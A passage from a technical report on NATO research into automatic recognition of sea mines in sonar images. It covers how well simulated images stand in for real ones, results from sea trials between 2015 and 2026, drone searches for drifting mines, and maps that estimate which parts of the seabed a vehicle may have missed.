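NATO already has standards for related information. *Specifications for Naval Mine Warfare Information and for Data Transfer* (2014) covers exchanges between mine-warfare units and national data centres, and *Minehunting Sonar Factors Affecting Performance, Measurement and Recording* (2015) covers the conditions that affect a mine hunt. Retraining a network also requires the sonar images, and preferably the raw echoes, from which the recipient can form all the images in the same way.

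A separate project at the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes technical standards, shows what such a format could include. It began in December 2023 and covers raw synthetic aperture sonar data, processed data or both, together with metadata and readings from related sensors. An engineer could use the metadata to see how two sonars differed before retraining a network. The project's stated scope does not mention labels for the objects in the images.

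Navies also need permission to use one another's data. CMRE's *Maritime Resource Enablers* reports that the centre opened its data catalogue to external NATO and national users in 2025, but does not say whether the catalogue includes labelled MUSCLE images. The centre also helped to build a sharing platform where users request datasets and owners control access. More than 150 people used it during exercises off Portugal in September 2025. That year's pilot concentrated on public and unclassified data, and sonar images of a navy's own mines may be harder to share.

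## How well do simulated sonar images stand in for real ones?

A navy that could train its classifiers on simulated images would need fewer sea trials and less data from its allies. The centre tried this in the 1990s with simulated shadows, and later built simulators for a low-frequency sonar meant to find buried mines. Simulation has worked best for geometric questions, such as how many views of a mine a classifier needs. It provides much weaker evidence about false alarms, because those depend on clutter, and a simulation includes only the clutter its designers thought to add.

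### The case against training at sea

Zerr, Stage and Guerrero worked at the centre when its main mine-hunting sonars were side-scan. In *Automatic Target Classification Using Multiple Sidescan Sonar Images of Different Orientations* (1997), they argued that a classifier trained on sea data is valid only for the type of seabed where the data came from, because the training images show the mine together with its interaction with its surroundings. To use the classifier anywhere, a navy would have to record every known mine in every type of environment and allow for changes over time, such as the seasons. Even ten mines on five seabeds in two seasons, seen from headings 5 degrees apart, would require 7,200 images.

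They therefore trained on simulated shadows of ten shapes: a sphere, a hemisphere, a truncated cone, a pyramid, two polyhedra, an upright cylinder and three horizontal ones. Some shapes represented mines lying on the seabed, and others represented sinkers, the weights that anchor moored mines.

The researchers chose the shadow over the highlight because the surroundings affect it less. Sound that bounces off the seabed onto a mine changes the highlight, and so does a small change of heading. The shadow is steadier, although ripples, pebbles and rocks can still alter its edges.

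### Height profiles and simulated shadows

A side-scan image consists of narrow strips, one for each sonar beam. In each strip that contains part of the shadow, the software reverses the shadow formula to estimate the object's height as AS/R, where A is the sonar's altitude, S the shadow's length and R the range to the shadow's far end. The list of heights, called the height profile, traces the object's outline as viewed from the sonar. With strips 20 cm wide, as in the study, an object a metre across gives only five heights.

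An upright cylinder, a horizontal cylinder seen from the side and a polyhedron can all have the same rectangular profile, but a second view at right angles to the first distinguishes them.

The simulator built objects out of triangles and seabeds out of small patches with rough or rippled relief. It then traced straight rays from the sonar and marked any surface they couldn't reach as shadow. For natural clutter, it turned polyhedra into irregular stones by repeatedly roughening their surfaces.

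Zerr and colleagues trained the classifiers on perfect profiles of each target at 72 headings. They then tested them on 12,000 objects at random headings, with random height errors of about 2.5 cm and height resolution limited to 5 cm. Such a large test is an advantage of simulation. When they used only 112 objects, four versions of the same classifier gave visibly different results. Two of the centre's later sea trials yielded even fewer target patches.

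### Classifiers that can reject the unfamiliar

If all ten shapes are equally likely beforehand, the best choice is the shape most likely to produce the observed profile. A single bell curve can describe the profiles of a sphere, which looks the same from every side, but not those of a long cylinder. Zerr and colleagues considered several more flexible methods:

- A multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network, separates the classes with sharp boundaries. But it can also give a high score to a profile far from any in its training data, which they thought would cause too many false alarms.
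- A radial basis function network covers the training profiles with many small bell curves. Its scores fall towards zero for profiles unlike any of them.
- A combined method multiplies the perceptron's score by a measure of how familiar the profile is. A Kohonen map, a grid of artificial neurons that arranges the training profiles by similarity, supplies this measure.
- The nearest-neighbour method takes a vote among the most similar training profiles, so one odd example can change the answer.

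The radial basis function network did best overall. Like the perceptron, the centre's later convolutional networks can give a confident score to a patch that resembles nothing in their training data, because their final score is a weighted sum.

### One, two and three views

This table gives the share of targets that the radial basis function network assigned to the correct shape out of ten. A false alarm is a simulated stone that the network classified as a target.

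| Views | Correct at 10% false alarms | Correct at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41.6% | 71.4% |
| Two, 5 degrees apart | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Two, 45 degrees apart | 66.9% | 85.2% |
| Two, 90 degrees apart | 75.7% | 90.7% |
| Three, 45 degrees apart | 82.4% | 92.0% |
| The same three, scores averaged | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| The same three, majority vote | 52.3% | 84.1% |

In the rows for two views and the first row for three, the network received the profiles joined into one long list. Joining them worked best, but it needs every view and precise angles between them. Averaging the scores from separate views is less accurate but still works if a view is missing.

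At a 20% false alarm rate, adding a second view at right angles to the first cut the error rate from 28.6% to 9.3%. A third view helped less. Zerr and colleagues recommended building a side-scan sonar that records three views at once, one straight out to the side and the others up to 45 degrees forward and back.

The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of extra views. At 10% false alarms, a second view only 5 degrees from the first raised the score by almost 23 points, although the object's outline barely changes over such a small angle. Most of that gain probably came from averaging out random height errors, which the simulator could draw independently for each view. The same seems to have happened with the truncated cone and the hemisphere, each of which looks the same from every heading. The network mistook 31.3% of the cones for hemispheres with one view, but only 7.3% with a second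 view 5 degrees away. At sea, the two views could share an error that averaging would not remove. For example, if the vehicle misjudged its altitude by 10% on both views, both heights would be wrong by 10%.

Even in simulation, the benefit of a second view disappeared when the height resolution worsened from 5 to 20 cm.

### What the simulated shadows left out

Zerr and colleagues wrote that their classification scores could not be generalised because they had not validated their model of natural objects by experiment. Their simulator also used a simplified model of echo strength and an ideal beam without side lobes, the weaker beams that leak out in other directions. For the height profiles, they assumed a straight track at constant speed.

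The false-alarm rates depend on the artificial stones. If real clutter behaved like them, a 20% rate would mean about 410 false alarms per square kilometre on a seabed with as many clutter patches as the one off Ostend. But real clutter also includes coral, tyres and other debris, which could give a much higher or lower rate.

To avoid relying on the stones, Zerr and colleagues also compared the ten targets only with one another. They treated two profiles as distinguishable if they differed by at least 30 resolution cells in total, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. With strips 10 cm wide, the score was 0.23 for one view, 0.72 for two at right angles and 0.86 for three. With strips 40 cm wide, it was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21, so three views at this width distinguished the targets about as well as one view at 10 cm.

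This result is more convincing than the false-alarm rates because it depends mainly on geometry. But it covers only the ten chosen shapes, and a different set of mines would give different scores.

### Simulating sound inside a buried mine

Shadow simulations are no use for a fully buried mine because it casts no shadow on the seabed. Low-frequency sound can reach the mine, as earlier experiments with buried cylinders showed. The sound can also enter the mine and make its shell vibrate, so the echo carries information about the mine's material and contents as well as its shape.

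The centre has built a high-resolution low-frequency synthetic aperture sonar for this purpose. Pailhas, Petillot and colleagues had worked on the idea in *Study, design and concept of low frequency SAS*, at Heriot-Watt University and the centre, then the NATO Undersea Research Centre. The later prototype has a two-dimensional array of transmitters and another of receivers, with elements that engineers can drive individually. Dugelay and colleagues say the receiver array lets the sonar collect three-dimensional data. They hoped the sonar would help on cluttered seabeds, where there are many false alarms.

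Ray tracing works poorly for low-frequency sonar because the waves are long compared with the target. At 20 kHz, the wavelength in water is 7.5 cm, so a half-metre mine is fewer than seven wavelengths wide, compared with 100 at MUSCLE's 300 kHz. Long waves bend around the mine, pass through it and travel along its shell, and a simulator has to model all of these waves and how they interfere.

The centre's simulations used SPECFEM2D, a program that computes how waves travel through water and solid ground. Stevens, Hanson and colleagues have used the same program to study how underwater sound passes into land at stations that listen for explosions. For a mine, the calculation works roughly like this:

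1. The engineer draws a cross-section of the water, the sediment and the target, and gives each material a density and wave speeds.
2. The program divides the cross-section into small elements and describes the motion within each by a set of polynomials.
3. A simulated pulse starts in the water. At each tiny step in time, the program calculates how every point pushes on its neighbours and moves them.
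4. Simulated receivers record the pressure that returns, much as a real sonar would.

The computation required rises steeply with frequency. With five points per wavelength, a square cross-section 10 metres on a side needs about 440,000 points at 20 kHz and 100 million at 300 kHz. A cube of that size would need about 300 million points at 20 kHz and a trillion at 300 kHz. A two-dimensional calculation takes much less computation, but a circle in the cross-section then represents an endless pipe, so the calculation cannot show the echo from the ends of a cylindrical mine.

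Ray tracing can make simulation faster, even at low frequencies, if some errors are acceptable. *SH-SAS* (2025), on reconstructing 3D objects from sonar echoes, used a ray tracer to simulate 54,000 sonar positions with a 10–30 kHz chirp. The simulator sorted the returning rays by arrival time and combined them with the chirp, but left out diffraction, the bending of waves around edges.

Wave simulators can vary burial and sediment one at a time, which is almost impossible at sea. *Modification of the acoustic response of a partially buried hollow cylinder* (Cristini, Pailhas and colleagues, 2019) studies how the echo changes with both. *Exploring the effect of underwater burial on the resonant behaviour* compares simple shells in seawater and in wet sand, filled with air, water or sand to imitate mines that have leaked or decayed. A classifier trained only on echoes from intact, air-filled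 shells might not recognise a flooded one.

The shell study also checks its numerical method against an established analytical solution. Agreement between the two shows that the program solves its equations correctly, but only measurements can show whether those equations describe a corroded mine in layered mud.

Dugelay and colleagues wanted a large database of simulated echoes because, they wrote, new recognition algorithms benefit greatly from such data. The centre showed in simulation that the low-frequency sonar might be able to distinguish objects made of different materials. Real sediment could blur the differences between materials, so this result still needs a test on measured echoes.

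### The rail experiment at La Spezia

In 2018 the centre mounted the unfinished sonar on a rail at La Spezia for TORHEX'18, the Target Oriented Rail-based Experiment, to gather scientific data with upgraded hardware and the full array of transmitters. Moving the sonar along the rail also let the team form synthetic aperture images. In a separate trial that year at Loch Goil, Scotland, the centre carried out the first phase of calibrating the transmitters.

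TORHEX'18 produced the first low-frequency images of relevant objects, and Dugelay and colleagues thought the images showed great potential for mine countermeasures. They also published a simulated echo from a PVC shell, but did not compare simulated and measured echoes from the same object, so their results do not show how accurate the simulators were.

On a rail, the sonar's path is well known, so if the simulated and real echoes differ, the cause is more likely to be the model of the target or sediment than an error in navigation. But an AUV drifts, rolls and meets currents, so agreement on a rail would not guarantee agreement at sea. The centre tested the low-frequency sonar at sea in 2023, aboard its coastal research vessel Leonardo. CMRE (2024) called the trial "very successful" but gave no classification scores.

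### Can a network tell simulated images from real ones?

In 2024, Blanford and Williams, at the University of New Hampshire and Pennsylvania State University, tested a simulator by training networks to tell simulated sonar images from measured ones. They reasoned that if a network cannot tell them apart, the simulated images should be good enough to train it. They called the difference between the two kinds of image the distribution gap.

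The researchers made the measurements in air, where work is cheaper and easier to control than underwater. They moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a 5-metre rail in 5 mm steps, and the loudspeaker sent out a chirp between 10 and 30 kHz. The targets were solid plastic spheres 10.2 cm wide on a flat board. For a rough background, the researchers replaced the spheres with a layer of small plastic pellets. They recorded 32 scenes of each kind, moving the spheres or sweeping the pellets with a broom between scenes.

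At the middle of the chirp, the wavelength in air was about 1.7 cm, so each sphere was about six wavelengths wide. In this respect, the experiment was closer to using a low-frequency sonar on a mine than to using MUSCLE at 300 kHz.

The simulator represented objects as points that scatter sound. For the spheres, it used the exact formula for a perfectly rigid sphere and added echoes that bounced once off the board. For the pellets, it placed points at random over the surface. Blanford and Williams tried five densities of these points, from 32 to 512 per metre, or about 0.5 to 9 per wavelength. Other researchers often recommend at least eight per wavelength.

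They tested fourteen small networks on images left out of training, and converted each network's area under the ROC curve, p, into a fidelity score:

α = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Perfect separation gives α = 0, and guessing gives α = 1. α can stay high even when the network does much better than guessing. At p = 0.75, where it ranks three out of four pairs correctly, α is still 0.81.

With spheres alone, the networks separated real from simulated images perfectly or almost perfectly. Blanford and Williams suspected that real spheres vibrate and have slightly rough surfaces, which the formula ignores. The loudspeaker may also have helped the networks tell the images apart, because its beam changes a great deal between 10 and 30 kHz but the simulator used the pattern measured at 10 kHz throughout.

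The simulated pellets did little better. Most networks gave α below 0.1, which means an area under the curve above about 0.987. It is unclear whether a higher point density helped. The paper states that α tended to fall as the density rose and that this shows better fidelity, but by its own definition a lower α means worse fidelity.

The scores rose when the researchers combined the two kinds of scene. Adding the same measured pellet background to real and simulated spheres made it harder for most networks to tell the spheres apart. Adding measured spheres to real and simulated backgrounds had a similar effect. Blanford and Williams suggested that cruder models might therefore be good enough for complicated scenes.

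That conclusion needs care, because the simulated parts were as inaccurate as before. A busy background may have kept these networks from detecting the errors, but a network trained to find mines could still learn from them. The combined images also lacked shadows, the whole basis of the centre's 1997 study, because adding a sphere's echo to a background does not remove the echo from the ground behind the sphere.

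The opposite mistake is also possible, because a network might recognize a simulated image by some detail unrelated to mines, such as the loudspeaker's beam. Blanford and Williams acknowledged that simulated images may be useful for training even when a network can identify them. They left for future work the more direct test of training a network on simulated images and having it classify real ones.

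Other groups can use a larger set of in-air measurements for such tests. *An in-air synthetic aperture sonar dataset of target scattering* (Blanford, Williams and colleagues, 2024) provides echoes from four types of target in four environments of increasing complexity. The data include the array's motion and the conditions in the room, so a simulator can reproduce each measurement closely.

### Which failures a simulator can reveal

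Failure in a simulation is often more informative than success. In the 1997 study, even three views were not enough to reliably distinguish a flat-ended cylinder from a round-ended one of the same size. The simulated shadows were cleaner than real ones, so a real sonar with the same resolution would be unlikely to do better using shadows alone. A simulator can also show which headings make two mines look alike, or at what range a shadow becomes too short to measure.

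Simulation can also isolate the effect of a known change in the water. Mobility Engineering's *Acoustic Detection Using Reverberation* describes a sonar model in which engineers imitated stirred-up sediment by raising the scattering in the water by 5 decibels, about a factor of three. They could then study the sediment's effect on detection with everything else unchanged.

Clutter is harder to simulate because an engineer can include only the kinds that somebody has thought of. If a simulator makes stones but no lobster pots, a classifier can score perfectly in every simulated test and still mistake every real lobster pot for a mine. Adding more simulated stones would make the score more precise but would not correct this error. Putting simulated mines into real images of the seabed partly solves the problem, because those images contain real clutter. The simulator would also have to darken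 the seabed behind each mine to make a shadow.

Simulations can reproduce some motion errors. Blanford and Williams measured how much position and sound speed varied in their experiment, and added random errors of the same size to the simulation. An engineer could do the same for an AUV's usual drift, but an unexpected current or a navigation fault would still produce blur that the simulation lacks. Similarly, an engineer can simulate the loss of one of MUSCLE's thirty-two channels, but only if someone suspects that a channel might fail.

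The centre could measure the combined effect of these omissions with its existing archive. It could train one network on simulated images and another on real images from several trials, then test both on images from a trial that neither was trained on. If the network trained on simulated images did as well as the other, a navy could prepare for a new seabed without visiting it first. A third network, trained on both kinds of image, would show whether simulation adds anything to the data the centre already has.

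In 2025 CMRE was still refining a physics-based simulator, which it describes as a way to model the performance of acoustic mine-sensing systems. CMRE gives no figures for the simulator's accuracy and does not say whether the simulator produces training images. Data from that year's SEPIEX25 trial could be used to check the simulator.

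## What did trials at sea reveal?

The centre has seldom published simulated predictions alongside results from the matching sea trials. When MUSCLE hunted exercise mines off Portugal in 2022, Pailhas and colleagues had software that predicted how well the vehicle would search each part of the area on its planned tracks. They published examples of these predictions but did not compare them with what the vehicle found. *Autonomous Naval Mine Countermeasures*, a talk the centre gave in 2018 about vehicles that steer by their own sonar images, also relied on simulation for its results. Most lessons from the sea trials therefore have to come from what failed or what the researchers changed.

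*Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* describes three experiments at sea. In one, the vehicle began with too high an estimate of its sonar's range. Planning with such an estimate puts tracks too far apart and leaves gaps between them. The vehicle reduced the gaps by adjusting the track spacing during the survey.

The centre may also hold results that it has not published. According to CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*, the centre's analysts assess how well NATO's minehunting ships perform in exercises and report quickly to Allied Maritime Command, the headquarters of NATO's naval forces.

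### Trials from 2015 to 2019

In May 2015 the centre's research ship Alliance worked in Belgian waters for the first time. AFCEA's *NATO Research Vessel Alliance Conducts Underwater Robot Research* describes ten days of trials off Ostend with Dutch and British navy teams. Several underwater robots surveyed the area at the same time so the teams could compare sonars and test vehicles that adapt to their surroundings. The article mentions strong currents and complex sea floors but gives no detection scores.

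If the NSM1 images came from this trial, the heavy clutter or the currents could explain why Gerg and Williams's echo-strength network scored lowest on them. Currents can push a vehicle off its heading and spoil its images.

Later in 2015 the centre took MUSCLE to Trident Juncture, a large NATO exercise. Defence and Security reported beforehand that the vehicle would survey "scientifically challenging seabed". The name of the TJM1 images suggests that they came from this exercise. If so, the same network scored higher there (0.995) than on any of the other four trials, and a seabed that researchers consider challenging may not be difficult for a network.

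The centre's most positive account is of a 2017 Greek exercise. In NATO STO's video transcript *CMRE Autonomous Naval Mine Countermeasures*, a speaker says the team was "able to find all the targets" with several types of vehicle and sensor. The speaker does not say how many targets there were or how many the ATR found without help from the other vehicles. If this was the 2017 trial off Patras in Williams's data, it also had the least cluttered seabed of the five.

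In 2018 the centre's engineers worked from the flagship of a NATO mine countermeasures group during Spanish and Italian exercises, as Naval Today's *NATO SNMCMG2 ships host AUV developmental tests* reported. The Spanish exercise was the centre's first demonstration of autonomous mine hunting from a military ship, and the team wanted to compare the autonomous vehicles with existing equipment. In Italy, the team linked MUSCLE to Black CAT and an Italian Navy REMUS 100 so that MUSCLE could send them its contacts to inspect more closely.

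Naval Today gives no detection rates and no result for the comparison. Dugelay and colleagues used the Spanish data to map where MUSCLE was most likely to miss a mine.

Another trial followed off Spain from 7 to 11 October 2019. According to DVIDS's *NRV Alliance conducts experimental mine countermeasure operations during exercise Dynamic Mariner 19*, some vehicles followed fixed courses and others determined autonomously how to scan the seabed. The centre does not seem to have published a comparison of the two methods on the same mines, which would have shown whether autonomy helped.

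### The 2022 exercises off Portugal

The centre published actual detection rates for its next major trial. From 5 to 30 September 2022, MUSCLE and BIONDo took part in two consecutive exercises between Sines and Sesimbra. The first, REP(MUS)22, was part of a yearly Portuguese-led series for unmanned vehicles. *Dynamic Messenger 2022* (Le Page, 2023) describes the second exercise as NATO's first for unmanned systems.

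The centre wanted to demonstrate a whole hunt, from the first survey to the identification of each mine. MUSCLE surveyed the area and reported possible mines. BIONDo then went to identify them with its acoustic camera, which has a range of 15 metres at 1.8 MHz and 5 metres at 3.0 MHz. The centre also worked with Italian, German and British teams, using a draft message standard that let different vehicles exchange tasks and contacts. On 21 September, for example, the shared map showed a mine-like contact from a German team.

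BIONDo must get close to a contact to see it. Pailhas and colleagues give its best navigation error as 0.04% of the distance travelled, but their example, 4 metres over a kilometre, is ten times as large. Even with the larger error, after travelling a kilometre to a mine BIONDo would have it within the camera's longer range, if MUSCLE had reported the right position and BIONDo was pointing the right way.

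Pailhas and colleagues reported that the whole chain worked with two different vehicles and no human between them. But the existing detector, presumably Mondrian, found only 28% of the targets.

The researchers also tried the single-stage design, which scores the whole sonar image instead of a few selected patches. It gave 56% of the targets a score above 0.5. They ran this test offline because the eight networks were too demanding for MUSCLE's onboard processor.

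If both percentages refer to the same targets, the networks recognised at least 28% of the targets in places where the detector had found nothing, which is at least 39% of the detector's misses. Those targets left enough of a trace in the sonar data for software to recognise them, so the detector or its settings must be partly responsible for missing them. The other misses could have many causes, including poor images, buried mines, ripples or low-lying targets. Pailhas and colleagues do not give a cause, so the 28% is not evidence that an unfamiliar seabed made the detector fail.

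They do not give the number of targets either. Eighteen is the smallest number that could produce both percentages, with 5 found by the detector and 10 by the networks. With so few targets, the detector's long-run detection rate in the same conditions could plausibly be from about 13% to 50%. With a hundred targets, the range would be about 20% to 37%.

The missing false alarm rate makes the 56% harder to judge. A program that scored every spot on the seabed at random between 0 and 1 would also score about half the targets above 0.5, along with about half of everything else. In earlier trials the centre's networks had separated mines from clutter far better than chance, but they were tested on selected patches rather than whole images. For one search area, Pailhas and colleagues show the first 22 contacts that scored above 0.5 but don't say how many were mines.

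The same exercises could have provided the missing comparison between predicted and actual results. The planning software uses a curve that gives the chance of detecting and classifying a mine at each distance from the vehicle's track, including the blind spot directly below the vehicle. It arranges the tracks to reduce the average chance of missing a mine or to make the coverage more even. Adding up the predicted chances at the known targets' positions would give the number of targets MUSCLE was expected to find.

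If the curve had given a 90% chance of detection at each target, the plan would have predicted more than three times as many finds as the detector could make at its 28% detection rate. Pailhas and colleagues published only an example of the curve, so nobody outside the centre can make this calculation for the real trial.

### The detector's ceiling

A classifier can only recognise a mine that the detector has passed to it. If D is the chance that the detector finds a mine and C is the chance that the classifier then recognises it, the chance that the vehicle reports the mine is

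D × C ≤ D

C cannot exceed 1, so with a 28% detector the vehicle reports at most 28% of the mines, however good the classifier is. Here is what some other combinations would give with 100 mines on the seabed:

| Mines the detector finds | Share the classifier recognises | Mines reported |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 90% | 25 |
| 28 | 100% | 28 |
| 56 | 90% | 50 |
| 90 | 90% | 81 |

For every 100 mines, making the 90% classifier perfect would add only three to those found, while doubling the detector's 28% rate would add twenty-five. A separate detector doesn't limit the single-stage networks, because they score every position themselves. Their 56% rate already includes the decision that an object is mine-like, so it compares with the combined rate of the detector and classifier, which is somewhat lower than 28%.

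MUSCLE's detections limit how many mines the later steps can find, because those steps work only on contacts that MUSCLE has already reported. BIONDo's camera reaches 15 metres at most, so it would come across an unreported mine only by luck.

The ceiling also changes how the classifier scores from earlier trials should be interpreted. Gerg and Williams reported areas under the ROC curve mostly above 0.98, but these measure only how well their networks ranked patches that reached the classifier. They exclude any mine the detector missed. On a new seabed, the detector could miss most of the mines while the classifier still scored 0.98.

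Several passes over the same mine might help, but passes are rarely independent. A detector that misses a half-buried mine from one side will often miss it from the other too. If each pass did have an independent 28% chance of success, two passes would find 48% of the mines, three would find 63%, and seven would find 90%. It is unclear whether the published 28% counts single views or mines that MUSCLE may already have passed several times.

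Another option is to loosen the detector's thresholds. Fawcett and Connors did this with the Australian data and more than doubled their finds, but they also got nearly six times as many false alarms. MUSCLE's classifier could reject many of the extra false alarms. If the detector passed on 60 patches per image instead of six, the networks would still process only about a sixth as much seabed as in the single-stage design. Loosening the thresholds would help only if the extra patches included the missed mines.

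The centre could also run fewer than eight networks. Williams's best phase network usually did better alone than in an ensemble, so leaving some out might not reduce accuracy much. But it is difficult to choose which to keep before the vehicle has reached the new site.

Running all eight after the mission avoids that choice. MUSCLE has a removable storage unit, so the crew could copy the images and process them on a larger computer. But BIONDo would have to wait for the extra contacts, and MUSCLE could not use them to change its course during the survey.

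### Image quality and mine shapes

The networks with extra outputs for image quality and target shape ran in real time aboard MUSCLE in 2022, but not as part of the full detection and classification chain. Pailhas and colleagues found that these networks recognised mines about as well as the older ones, which gave only a yes-or-no answer.

Discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20%, which would spare BIONDo about a fifth of its wasted trips, but it also slightly lowered the share of mines that the networks recognised. The reduction in false alarms is small compared with the tenfold difference in clutter between Ostend and Patras. Because the filter can only remove contacts, it cannot recover mines that the detector missed.

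The networks gave the correct shape for 64% of the Manta mines they received, which are truncated cones, and 48% of the Rockans, which are low and wedge-shaped. Random guessing among the four available shapes would be right 25% of the time. Pailhas and colleagues consider the predicted shape accurate when the quality estimate is high, so many of the errors may come from poor images.

In the centre's 1997 simulation, a network identified up to 71% of shapes correctly from a single view. Scores at sea were lower, but the difference does not measure how optimistic the simulation was, because the 1997 network used only shadows, chose among different shapes and had to reject simulated stones.

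Mislabelling a mine's shape does less harm than missing the mine. If the network labels a Rockan as a cylinder but scores it as a mine, BIONDo will still visit it.

### New sonar data in 2025

The centre's next sonar trial with a published link to mine recognition was SEPIEX25, held mainly to collect data. CMRE reports that 23 outside participants represented seven NATO nations. The research vessel Leonardo supported the trial in October 2025, according to CMRE's *Vessels*.

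CMRE has not published the seabed types, the number of targets or any scores. Researchers could still use the data to answer a question that the 2022 exercises left open, if they keep some of the site out of training and record every target the detector misses as well as those the classifier rejects.

### Drifting mines

The centre has also started to look for mines from the air. A drifting mine floats with the current, so a sonar pointed at the seabed is the wrong tool for finding it. Such mines have become a serious danger in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey have neutralised more than 150 of them, according to MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026).

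The project began in early 2024 and held a sea trial, DRAVEX24, off La Spezia that December. Willett, in *NATO's CMRE develops AI-enhanced capability for detecting drifting mines*, reported that the trial lasted seven days, five of them at sea, and combined two types of sensor. The centre is considering flying a long-range drone from the shore to check reported mines and look for new ones, or launching a drone from a ship to watch the water around it.

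Glare, light and temperature cause the same problem for these cameras as the seabed does for sonar. In CMRE's *Getting the Drift*, the project's leader, Metin Pekkaptan, explains that a mine seen from 100 metres up is a black dot a few pixels across. If the dot covers 16 pixels, a glint of sunlight on four of them changes a quarter of the mine's image. A half-metre mine in one of MUSCLE's images covers about 1,100 pixels, so a disturbance of four pixels would matter much less.

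The background also changes faster than a seabed. A cloud can cover the sun within a minute, and wind can cover a calm sea with whitecaps in an afternoon. A network trained to detect dark dots on bright water might do badly at dusk, when the water is dark too.

Pekkaptan's team gathered about 50 GB of images in a single day to train its networks. At 10 MB per photograph, that would be about 5,000 photographs, all showing one day's weather and a few test mines. More variety would require images from other days and other seas.

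The centre planned to add infrared images, which can show the heat of a mine's metal casing. Infrared works without daylight but requires a temperature difference between the casing and the water. This difference changes with the weather and the time of day, so training images would have to cover those changes as well.

In September 2025 the centre took its ASTROFLY drone, carrying software to detect and classify floating mines, to that year's exercises off Portugal. The next month, at a NATO event in Istanbul, one of its drones found, tracked and reported drifting mines autonomously. CMRE calls both demonstrations successful but does not report how many mines the drones missed or how many false alarms they raised. The flights off La Spezia, Portugal and Turkey took place in different waters and seasons. Scoring a network on each site separately, after training it only on data from the others,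 would show how well it performs in a new sea.

### The 2026 exercises

The Portuguese exercise was even larger in 2026. NATO (2026) counted more than 3,700 participants, 300 unmanned systems and representatives of 36 navies between 31 August and 25 September. Vavasseur (2026) reported in *US and German Navies Conduct Minelaying Operations at REPMUS 26* that American and German forces laid exercise mines from a Portuguese patrol ship. Vavasseur used photographs to identify cylindrical mines meant to rest on the seabed, spherical mines that float on a cable above an anchor, and moored mines shaped like truncated cones.

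The moored mines pose a different problem for a classifier trained on objects lying on the bottom, because the anchor lies on the seabed and the mine floats above it. The centre's 1997 simulation included these anchors' shapes, but the shape outputs that MUSCLE used in 2022 had no separate category for them.

Neither NATO nor Vavasseur reports any results from the centre's classifiers. The centre's most visible work at sea that year was Task Force X-Arctic, which tests unmanned systems for monitoring the far north and does not involve mine hunting. Its ship Alliance left La Spezia for the Arctic on 6 June (Bahtić, 2026, *NATO kicks off TFX-Arctic to test uncrewed systems in High North*). The detection rates of 28% and 56% from 2022 appear to be the latest that the centre has published for its mine-hunting sonar at sea.

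## Can the vehicle estimate what it is missing, and adapt?

The trial team calculated the detection rates from Portugal by comparing MUSCLE's reports with known targets. Nobody has a list of the mines in a real minefield, so the vehicle has to estimate its own misses from the images it records. The centre does this with a residual risk map, which divides the seabed into small squares and gives each one the estimated probability that the ATR would miss a mine there. MUSCLE can use these estimates to change its tracks during a survey, and a navy can use them to decide where to look again or which areas its ships should avoid. But the model behind the map, like the ATR, learned from past surveys, so its estimates can also be wrong on a new seabed.

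### How the risk map works

The model uses range, ping-to-ping correlation and image texture, according to Dugelay and colleagues. Ping-to-ping correlation is a form of coherence, so it falls when noise spoils the image. The texture measures vary with the type of seabed. The model uses these inputs to estimate a probability of detection, P_d, for each square, and the residual risk is 1 − P_d.

To learn how the inputs affect detection, the model needs reference data: images of targets at known positions, with a record of which ones the ATR found. As a much simplified version of the calculation, suppose the reference data include ten targets on ripples at a range of about 100 metres, and the ATR found seven. If all detection rates seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 89%. If the ATR had found 70 out of 100, the estimate would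 be 70%, with an interval from 60% to 78%.

The centre's model also gives an interval for each square. In a map from the 2018 Spanish exercise, Dugelay and colleagues added the standard deviation to the expected risk, so that uncertain squares scored higher. On such a map, a square with a risk of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.20 would score 0.35 and get a second look before a square with a risk of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which would score 0.25.

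Splitting reference data by conditions quickly leaves too few examples to measure detection rates precisely. Williams tested the centre's 2015 detector on images covering about 160 square kilometres, with just over 1,100 chances to detect a target. Dividing these among five types of seabed, five bands of range and two levels of image quality would leave about 22 for each combination. A detection rate of 70% measured on 22 chances has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A model can narrow this margin by borrowing data from similar conditions, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how well the model measures similarity.

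The method works with any sonar and any ATR that has reference data. If the centre changes its ATR, it can run the new software on its stored images and count the misses again. A new sonar would need its own trial with known targets.

### The detector's misses and the type of seabed

Part of the risk can be calculated without learning from past detections. *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery* gives formulas for the chance that a mine fails Mondrian's brightness tests. The same formulas can also estimate the remaining risk in a particular image from the noise and seabed brightness measured there.

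Suppose one test requires the average brightness of 25 independent pixels to be less than half that of the surrounding seabed. If the shadow contrast is 5 decibels, a real shadow is about a third as bright as the seabed, and under the gamma model it fails the test less than 1% of the time. If the contrast drops by 2 decibels, to 3, the shadow is half as bright as the seabed, exactly at the threshold, and it fails almost half the time.

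Gips and Williams illustrated the method on the centre's existing sonar data. The abstract gives no scores, so it does not show how closely the predicted misses matched the real ones. The calculation needs the brightness statistics of a particular kind of mine, and it covers only the core of the detector, not the classifier.

The type of seabed is harder to work out from an image. Williams (2015), in *Through the sonar seafloor characterization using lacunarity*, noted that the best texture measures of the time often failed to distinguish flat seabed from Posidonia, a Mediterranean seagrass. Seagrass can hide more than half of a mine's shadow, so if it were classified as flat sand, the risk map would understate the risk in that area. Williams proposed measuring lacunarity, which describes how much pixel brightness varies across a patch.

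In 2022 Bart Gips, then at the centre, published another method in *Texture-based seafloor characterization using Gaussian process classification*. A Gaussian process compares each new patch with its training examples and gives a probability for each type of seabed. With the usual similarity measures, the probabilities become less decisive as a patch gets less like any of the examples. This is useful on a new seabed, where an ordinary network may still assign a high probability to one type. Pailhas and colleagues cite this work and the Mondrian study as the basis for the seabed and risk maps that MUSCLE computed on board in 2022. They do not report the accuracy of either map.

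### Performance curves and risk maps

Mine hunters traditionally plan with a P(y) curve, which gives the chance of finding a mine at each sideways distance y from the vehicle's track. Pailhas and colleagues explain that planning software such as MCM EXPERT treats the search area as a uniform channel and analyses a single cross-section of it. The result can vary across the channel but not along its length.

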